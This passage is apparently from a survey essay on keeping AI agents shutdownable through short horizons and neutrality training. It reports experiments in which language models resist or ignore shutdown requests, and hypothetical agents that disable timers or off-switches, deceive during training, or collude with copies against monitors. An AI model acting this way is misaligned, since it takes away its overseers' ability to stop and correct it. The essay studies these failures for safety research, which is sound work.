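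The weakness of this design is that it gives no weight to whether the agent will keep the safety rules later. Tomorrow's rules will reduce its task reward somewhat, so today's agent would benefit from weakening them, just as an agent with a rolling window may benefit from restricting its later choices. Only today's rules restrain it. They require the operator's approval, forbid the agent from lying to get it, and penalize the agent for changing its own objectives. But if the agent truthfully proposes new wiring for the coffee machine that will disable the switch three rounds later, a test that looks one step ahead won't detect the problem.

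The commenter's point about certainty also applies to the number c. The low-impact score depends on the agent's beliefs, so a penalty could be as small as 0.0001, and α₄ would then have to be more than 20,000 times Bα₅. Nayebi suggests either rounding small penalties up or ignoring impacts below some threshold. Ignoring small impacts lets the agent do ordinary work, but it could then make a hundred changes, each just below the threshold, without any penalty for their combined effect. The paper's latest version describes the framework as a guide to what engineers should measure, and does not present it as ready for use in current language models.

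### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a complete run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The design does not rank objectives and relies on dropping Completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of two options or likes both equally.

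Under POST, the agent that discovers facts prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, but has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and either long run. Thornley's Second Theorem rules out this pattern for an agent with complete preferences.

The agent can still be patient. It may prefer 4 units now and 7 later to 5 now and 5 later, because both runs have the same length. But if one run gives 5 now and 5 later, and another gives 5 now followed by shutdown, the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. The proof that a patient agent will give up units to interfere with its shutdown button requires such a preference or indifference, so it fails for this agent.

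Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. POST alone is not enough for safety, because an agent offered a guaranteed short run or a guaranteed long one will sometimes choose the long one, even if that means delaying its own shutdown.

The protection comes from a further property, Neutrality+. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe Neutrality+ roughly as maximising expected utility while taking the probabilities of the different lengths as fixed. Such an agent acts as though nothing it does could change when it shuts down.

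A later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* illustrates this with an agent drafting a mayor's speech. There is a 60 percent chance of an early shutdown, which would leave a draft worth 4 points, and a 40 percent chance of a late one, which would allow a draft worth 9. The agent can spend time changing the chances to 30 and 70 percent, but either draft would then be worth one point less.

- Leaving the chances alone has an expected score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0.
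- Changing them has an expected score of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5.

An ordinary maximiser changes the chances of early and late shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each shutdown time. It leaves the chances alone because doing so gives it 4 rather than 3 if shutdown is early, and 9 rather than 8 if shutdown is late.

Neutrality forbids an agent from sacrificing performance to influence shutdown, which leaves two gaps. If influencing shutdown requires no sacrifice, the agent has no reason to avoid it, much as a strictly myopic agent has no reason to choose among actions that tie. And if an action improves the result for every run length, the agent will take it even if it also delays shutdown. For example, neutrality would not stop a coffee robot from cutting the cable to its off-switch if doing so let it power a second machine, because it would then make more coffee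 in both short and long runs.

### How the training works

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward for training such agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same situation many times, 32 in the later experiments, and each time it chooses a trajectory of a given length, the reward for choosing that length again falls. The discount does not depend on how long a reward is delayed.

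If the reduction factor is 0.8 and the agent has chosen the short run four times and never the long run, it earns only 0.8⁴ (about 0.41) times as much for the next short run as for an equally good long run. The agent can't tell the repetitions apart, so it does best by choosing at random.

The reward also divides the value of the coins an agent collects by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Collecting 2 out of 2 in a short run counts as much as 4 out of 4 in a long one, so the agent gains nothing from the extra time itself.

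Two measures show whether the training worked. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.75 for a split of 79 to 21, and 0 if the agent always makes the same choice. Usefulness is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

### Results in gridworlds and language models

Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents in small grids with coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested the agents in grids they had not seen. Agents trained with an ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0, while those trained with DReST had 0.75 under PPO and 0.77 under A2C.

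The DReST agents also scored higher on the usefulness measure above, at 0.74 with either algorithm, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had been more useful in the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting their behaviour too closely to those grids.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written scenarios about collecting coins. In 1,000 new scenarios, this DReST model chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, whereas a model trained with an ordinary reward always chose the best long run. They then gave both models a chance to influence a human overseer in a way that raised the expected reward but reduced oversight. The ordinary model did so in 91 of 100 scenarios, and the DReST model in 47.

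The later write-up reports results for two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were trained on scenarios with guaranteed outcomes, but the test of whether they would give something up to influence shutdown used 500 prompts with uncertain outcomes, as in the mayor's speech example.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
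| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

In the second row, Qwen's figure passed 0.5 and Llama's moved further below it. If the training had only made the models more random, both figures would have moved towards 0.5, so the results support Thornley's prediction that POST leads towards neutrality.

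In further tests, Qwen was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown left the result unchanged, and favoured influencing it when doing so improved the result at every length. Both gaps in the property therefore appeared in practice. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even in these cases, so it seems to have learned a broader aversion than the theory requires.

A truly neutral agent would never give up anything to influence shutdown. An agent that does so 30 percent of the time would have a 97 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten independent opportunities. Always taking the model's most likely answer would almost eliminate this behavior in the tests, but it would also eliminate the random choice between lengths. The models were also only choosing options in a written scenario and did not face an actual shutdown.

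### Random choice here and in consensus

Ben-Or's consensus protocol looks similar to a POST agent because it also relies on chance. Its computers toss a coin when no value has enough support, and a POST agent chooses at random when its options differ in length. In both cases, the choice is random where the rules favor no option, and an impossibility theorem no longer applies.

The coin tosses serve different purposes, though. In consensus, they let the protocol make progress, and an unlucky toss only adds another round. Agreement does not depend on the tosses.

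For a POST agent, a single unlucky coin toss can be a safety failure. In a gridworld, a perfectly neutral agent presses the button that delays shutdown in half of its runs, so over ten separate runs with one such button each, it has a 99.9 percent chance of pressing at least one. Repeating the toss makes a consensus protocol more certain to reach a decision, but it makes this agent more likely to delay shutdown at least once. The random choice is evidence that the agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Safety then depends on whether that lack of preference leads to neutrality, a step with no counterpart in Ben-Or's protocol.

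### What the agent gives up

Thorstad compares a POST agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and either way you would be better off keeping the money. The argument ignores that paying taxes affects whether you go to jail. Similarly, a POST agent does its best for each possible run length but ignores that it could choose a better length. Thorstad thinks longer runs are often better because they give an agent time to do more good.

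In Thorstad's coin example, the number of coins lost can grow without limit, but the share lost is at most half when there are two equally likely run lengths. An agent that does its best for whichever length it gets will collect, on average, at least half of what an ordinary agent would. If the short run offers 2 coins and the long run offers 100, it averages 51, just over half of the 100 available in the long run. With more lengths, the agent may collect a smaller share, since the best length may come up only one time in ten.

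*Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that its measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary notion. Counting all the coins would be closer, but an agent could then score well only by preferring longer runs, which is the preference the training is meant to remove. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, because they plan like capable agents that are certain they can't affect when they shut down. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring how much such agents achieve over runs of all lengths.

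The extra training time seems modest. In the gridworlds, DReST agents overtook ordinary ones on new grids within the first 10 million of 100 million training steps, despite the repetitions. Llama-3.2-3B, however, took considerably longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with an ordinary reward.

Part of what Thorstad counts as a loss is behaviour the shutdown problem is meant to exclude, since the agent in the example earns its extra coins by postponing its own shutdown. When people set the length of the run, a POST agent gives up nothing of this kind, because an operator who wants more coffee can leave the robot on for another hour. The agent's indifference to run length is a real loss when it can judge better than its operators that it needs more time. For example, a robot one step from finishing a long repair when its shift ended would have no reason to spend any effort asking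 for an extension.

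## Whether capable agents stay within such limits

All of these designs assume that the limit on the agent stays in place. The corresponding assumption for a network is fairly safe, because no router gains by holding a message past the time bound, but an agent might gain a great deal by removing its limit. Suppose the coffee robot's score counts every cup it delivers in a year, but its owners have fitted a timer that cuts its power for good after the first ten-hour day. At one cup an hour, the robot delivers 10 cups if it leaves the timer alone and 3,650 if it can work every day of the year. Even if it spent the whole first day trying to disable the timer and delivered nothing, it would deliver more cups on average as long as its chance of success was better than about 1 in 364.

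A more capable agent finds more ways around the same limit, and it may need only one. The adversary that picks the worst case in consensus proofs is hypothetical, whereas a real agent may be searching for that case itself.

The objection applies to limits that people impose from outside and to agents that training failed to make short-sighted, but not to a strictly myopic robot, which would gain nothing from a longer horizon. It partly applies to agents with a rolling window, since they may gain within the window by restricting their later choices. A strictly myopic robot also has no reason to protect its limit, so the limit can still disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

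### Short-range training with long-range results

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training an agent with a discount factor of 0 makes it myopic, as developers might expect. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action, so its reward at each step depends on both its current action and its previous one.

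| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected at the last step | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and takes 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. A strictly myopic agent should still defect every time. An agent that cooperates fails this test, because it is giving up reward now for more reward later.

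Krueger and colleagues trained agents with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when it earns more reward. With a discount factor of 0, these agents almost always defected, as intended. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but with large populations the agents often learned to cooperate.

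The extra layer of selection compares learners by their reward at the last step of each interval. A learner that has been cooperating reaches that step in the better state and scores 0, while a steady defector scores −1/2. Selection therefore copies the cooperators, even though the method that trains each learner gives no weight to future reward.

This happened even when the interval was a single step, so a longer timescale could not fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suspected that selection also favoured cooperation through a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago. They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer layer that maximised total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and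 no outer layer. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time.

The Q-learning agent doesn't value the future, but the table helps explain why it behaves much as if it did. While mostly cooperating, it occasionally tries defecting and earns 1/2, so its estimate of defecting's value rises until it switches. It then begins each step having just defected, so defecting again earns −1/2, and it soon rates defecting below cooperating again.

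Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Context swapping brought cooperation close to its level without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and one-step intervals.

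The remedy failed in a more realistic setting, a simulated news service whose recommendations changed readers' interests and affected which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made it change readers faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, those trained this way changed readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it, and context swapping did not prevent this.

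These systems are very small. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma has one adjustable number, and none of the experiments involves shutdown. But the experiments show that a trained agent's horizon need not match the discount factor in its training code. Any process that keeps whatever does best over a long period can select for behaviour that improves results over that period. A company does this manually when it tries several versions of a model for a month and releases the one with the best results.

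Training can also fail in a way that is harder to detect. An agent that already has long-term goals, and understands that it is in training, may act short-sightedly so that training does not change those goals. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes this kind of deception as giving up reward now for reward later, which a truly myopic agent would never do. But myopic behaviour during training does not show that an agent is myopic. A commenter on the essay doubts that rewarding the right behaviour will ever be enough, and expects that developers will have to work directly on the agent's internal reasoning.

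### Cooperation between time steps and copies

Even an agent that gives no weight to the future might act for the benefit of later agents. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button unrelated to shutdown. Pressing it adds 1 to the agent's reward in the present episode and subtracts 10 in the next, so a myopic agent should press it.

But suppose the agent knows that its predecessor, one episode earlier, reasoned exactly as it does. If the agent presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, and the agent's total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and the agent's total is 0. So it refrains, which benefits its successor, even though it cares only about its own reward. The essay calls this reasoning "superrationality". By the same logic, an agent might work to keep later copies running because it expects that earlier copies did the same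 for it.

Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, including the one that presses it if that agent is already past that point. An agent that is unsure of the date expects to lose 10 times the probability that it is past step 1,000. If that probability is more than 10 percent, it doesn't press the button. An agent that can't tell whether it is still in training could reason the same way.

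Whether an agent cooperates with its predecessors depends on how it makes decisions. An agent that uses causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause. Its predecessor has already chosen, so pressing is worth 1 more than refraining whatever that choice was, and the agent presses. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests going further and building agents with a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. These agents would never cooperate with copies of themselves, doubt which step they were at, or turn themselves into agents that reason differently.

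The essay raises a problem with the last condition. Agents that cooperate with their copies earn more in many situations, so a causal reasoner might rewrite itself to become such an agent. This doesn't seem to be a problem for a strictly myopic agent, because rewriting itself can't change what its predecessors did, and it gives no weight to what its new self would earn. An agent that plans several steps ahead could gain from the change, which is another reason a short horizon is less reliable than strict myopia.

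According to a later comment on the essay, current training tends to make agents safer. The usual methods reinforce individual actions, and defecting earns more in a prisoner's dilemma. By this reasoning, reward-seeking agents are unlikely to collude, provided that developers train them in situations similar enough to the ones they will meet. Selection among whole agents, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, could favour cooperation instead.

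Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) applies this to a common safety measure, in which one copy of a model monitors another. Fitness-seekers are AI systems that aim mainly to do well by the standards of their training, for instance by getting a high reward in the current episode. If the monitor cares only about its own reward, it gains by reporting a misbehaving copy and gains nothing by protecting it. This makes it a better monitor than one that shares a long-term goal with the copy it watches. The advantage weakens once a copy can misbehave too subtly for people to confirm, because the monitor then expects no reward for reporting it. The misbehaving copy might also offer to reward the monitor after taking control.

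Whether an agent stays within such limits also depends on how long it believes its episode is. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match one conversation or one job. An agent rewarded after a single small job has little time to do anything drastic, but the same agent has months if it treats its whole deployment as one episode. Developers might therefore aim for an agent that cares only about the result of its present action, since almost no agent could seize control in one action. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that MONA-style training could produce such an agent. But it gives little weight to the claim that collusion is difficult, because the arguments for that claim are fragile.

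### Short-sighted agents that build far-sighted ones

An agent can create a far-sighted system without extending its own horizon. Suppose the owners of a strictly myopic robot ask it to write a program that will run the coffee machines in a large building. They test the program in a simulator and immediately reward the robot according to how many cups the program would deliver in a year. A program that plans for the whole year does best, so the robot writes one. The robot has stayed within its limit, but the new program has a strong incentive to keep itself running.

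The robot does not prefer long-horizon programs, and would write a short-horizon one if that earned more reward. So the people who set its reward determine the new program's horizon. They could refuse any program that plans more than a day ahead, but they would have to recognise such programs, and short-horizon programs would score worse on their own test.

In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain why it is hard to design an agent that keeps its own shutdown button and installs one in every robot it builds. The piece is part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One simple design scores the agent on its task until someone presses the button, and on shutting down cleanly after that. An agent scored this way would build successors with the same scoring. But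 if one half of the score becomes easier to earn than the other, the agent has a reason to cause or prevent the button press.

Making the two halves equally attractive works only until the robot's expectations change. Suppose the coffee robot expects to make seven more cups, and its designers make shutdown worth seven cups. Then the coffee machine breaks down and the robot expects to make only three. Shutdown is now worth four cups more than carrying on, so the robot has a reason to alarm its owners into pressing the button. A strictly myopic robot avoids this problem if both the cups and the shutdown reward come later, but it has no reason to give its successors a button.

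Long-term goals could also appear in an agent that began without them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) calls this instability. One copy of a deployed model might pick up an ambitious goal by chance, or because a user gives it an unusually ambitious task. The goal could then spread to other copies through stored memories, shared documents or further training, so it might need to arise only once. If it arose in one session in ten million, it would appear about every ten days in a service with a million sessions a day.

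As a precedent for the spread, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. The episode shows that an odd trait can spread through what a model reads, but the trait was a persona rather than a plan. The paper describes its analysis as speculative, but the details don't affect its practical advice that developers should not assume an agent will still have the same motives months after deployment begins.

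### Whether competence works against correction

Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is more fundamental than any of these routes. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" in another part of the supplement, *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*. They argue that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and working around obstacles, and that a programmer's restriction is an obstacle to almost any goal. They conclude that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably damage one or both of those qualities.

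This argument is strong against timers, memory wipes and other barriers that limit an agent's horizon, but weaker against short-sighted objectives, because they give the agent nothing to work around. Someone who shares the MIRI view could answer that problems such as curing a disease need plans that span years, so a system that solves them must contain long-range reasoning somewhere. That is true, but the reasoning can serve a short-range aim or take place in an overseer, as in MONA.

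Critics raise two general objections. One is that the MIRI argument models an agent as maximising a single fixed score, which describes neither people nor present language models very well. The other is that the argument is hard to test before the systems it concerns exist. Its defenders count a model's resistance to correction as confirmation, but when a model complies, they can say that it was not yet capable enough for the argument to apply.

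Paul Christiano is more hopeful. He argues that a roughly corrigible agent will help people make it more corrigible. It knows that its overseers would want its remaining faults fixed, so it reports them, and each round of correction makes the next one easier. Max Harms has built a research strategy on the same idea. If this is right, developers don't need to get the horizon exactly right at the first attempt, because a roughly short-sighted agent would help them find the cases in which it plans too far ahead.

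*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* replies with an analogy. A shipbuilder with no earlier designs to copy has to promise that a cargo ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, which the builder fixes. After that the tests find nothing more, but most of the difficulty remains, and only an understanding of waves, salt and metal will help with it.

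An agent that seems to plan only a short way ahead in hour-long tasks might not stay that way after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought about why it does what it does. It can report the faults it knows about, but it is not much better placed than its developers to predict how it will change. Training against each fault that turns up may also remove the symptom and leave the cause.

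The essay concludes that this way of building advanced systems is almost certain to fail. The writer bases that confidence on attempts to imagine designs that would pass every test and go wrong later, and anyone who looks hard for such designs will find them. The argument gives good reason to doubt that tests alone can confirm a short horizon, but it does not establish that agents with short horizons will develop longer ones.

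### What the shutdown tests found

Tests on current models give some evidence about how far ahead an agent has to look before it resists shutdown. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 usually resisted shutdown, but how often they did so depended heavily on the instructions. According to Thorstad, telling the models to comply reduced resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interrupted its work left Grok 4's rate at 67 percent. That rate fell to 2 percent only when the researchers wrote that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

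Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials for each version of the instructions.

| Instructions or situation | Trials in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
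| Shutdown takes priority over the maths problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 percent figure counts only immediate compliance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda treated any other action as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early, so the other 93 percent of trials did not necessarily involve resistance. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 trials each. No failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

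The model's written reasoning suggests that it had not complied because of a perceived need to finish the problems, or at least save its progress. In a third of the failures without a warning, and in 89 percent of those with one, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

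The models resisted shutdown to finish one short task and accepted it once they had finished, just as an agent whose horizon ended with its task would. Under the safe-horizon formula, even a few remaining steps are enough to make an agent resist when interfering takes little effort. A horizon as long as the task can therefore prevent an agent from resisting shutdown after the task, but not during it.

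However, clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance without changing the models' horizons. Under those instructions, finishing the problems after a shutdown order no longer counted as success. For these models in this setting, clear priorities reduced resistance more than a shorter horizon could have, without making the models less useful.

People disagree about how reassuring this is. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one commenter argued that the model had still inferred that shutdown would interfere with its goal, and only gave priority to explicit instructions. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that would help a model reach its goal, and the commenter expected such reasoning to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that the results show only a narrow kind of reasoning, in which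 the model tries to avoid shutdown because of the task it is doing, and are not evidence that training has made it try to preserve itself in general. The commenter saw no real difference, because an agent that reasons this way about one task can do so about any other.

Both could be right. The narrow kind is the bigger problem for a designer of short-horizon agents, because limiting the horizon is mainly meant to prevent a lasting goal of survival.

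*ShutdownMod* tested newer models on ordinary software work. Biyani and colleagues let each model check a digital signature that proved the request was genuine, so that they could distinguish reluctance from doubt about who was asking. They also ran tests in which nobody could verify the request, and others in which it was a fake hidden in a file or a query result. The next table gives their results on Terminal-Bench 2.

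| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

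Fable 5 ignored 23 percent of the requests it couldn't verify, but it also ignored 31 of the 32 fakes, and it always stopped when it could check the signature. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly all requests, including fake ones. Much of what looks like resistance in the middle column may be sensible caution.

Doubt about the sender does not explain all the failures. In the recorded conversations with developers, 61 percent of failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Across the three sets of tasks, 12 to 26 percent of the reasons models gave for not stopping were that the task came first. In one software repair task, Kimi K3 was asked to stop because tokens were running short. It treated the request as a deadline, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

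With signatures available, the models complied most often when the request said the team had cancelled the task. This fits the idea that they were acting for the sake of the task, since cancelling it leaves nothing to finish. In the conversations with developers, they failed to stop in 0.3 percent of those cases, compared with 2.7 percent for a plain request to stop. But the rate was almost as low, at 0.4 percent, when a human overseer ordered an emergency halt without cancelling anything, so wording and authority matter as well.

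Biyani and colleagues note that they tested only goals that users gave the models openly. An agent that had acquired a goal of its own during training might resist more.

### When developers lengthen the horizon

The company that built an agent has reasons to extend its planning horizon, so the agent may never need to escape that limit itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks that leading models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

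An agent can complete long tasks without having a long planning horizon. It may do a day's human work in minutes, and it could in principle choose each step for its immediate reward. But most ways of training an agent to complete a long task reward it for the final result, which teaches it to give weight to distant steps. Customers also pay for finished work, so a company that sold an agent with a one-hour horizon would lose them to a competitor whose agent could complete a whole project.

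Several companies now offer personal agents that run around the clock and manage a user's messages, purchases and appointments. These agents have no final step at which their reward is settled, so designers can't simply give them an end date. Designers could treat each errand as a separate episode and erase the agent's memory in between, but people want an assistant that remembers on Friday what they asked for on Monday. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also predicts that long-term goals will spread partly through shared memory.

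Competition also affects how developers respond to test results. *Fitness-Seekers* describes a developer whose tests keep showing that a model has the wrong motives. The developer can release the model anyway, train it until the warning signs disappear, or fall behind its rivals. Training against the warning signs is the most tempting choice and may be the worst, because it could leave a model whose motives are just as bad but harder to detect. A developer whose supposedly short-sighted agent kept planning ahead would face the same choice, and would also be tempted to keep the planning because it made the product better.

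If individual companies can't keep horizons short on their own, governments could require it. Michael Cohen, who led the work on BoMAI, proposed something close to this with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and others in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. They argue that no test can establish the safety of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, meaning one that chooses plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous, and if the opportunity isn't real, the agent may notice and behave well. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents above some level of capability, and control the resources needed to build them.

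Under the proposal, no one has to prove that a particular agent will respect its limits, but regulators would have to decide which agents count as long-term planners. They could classify agents by training method, which they could check in a developer's records, but they would miss agents like Krueger and colleagues', which learned to invest in the future even though they were trained with a discount factor of 0. Classifying agents by behaviour would catch those, but it would also catch MONA agents, which carry out long plans only because an overseer approves each step.
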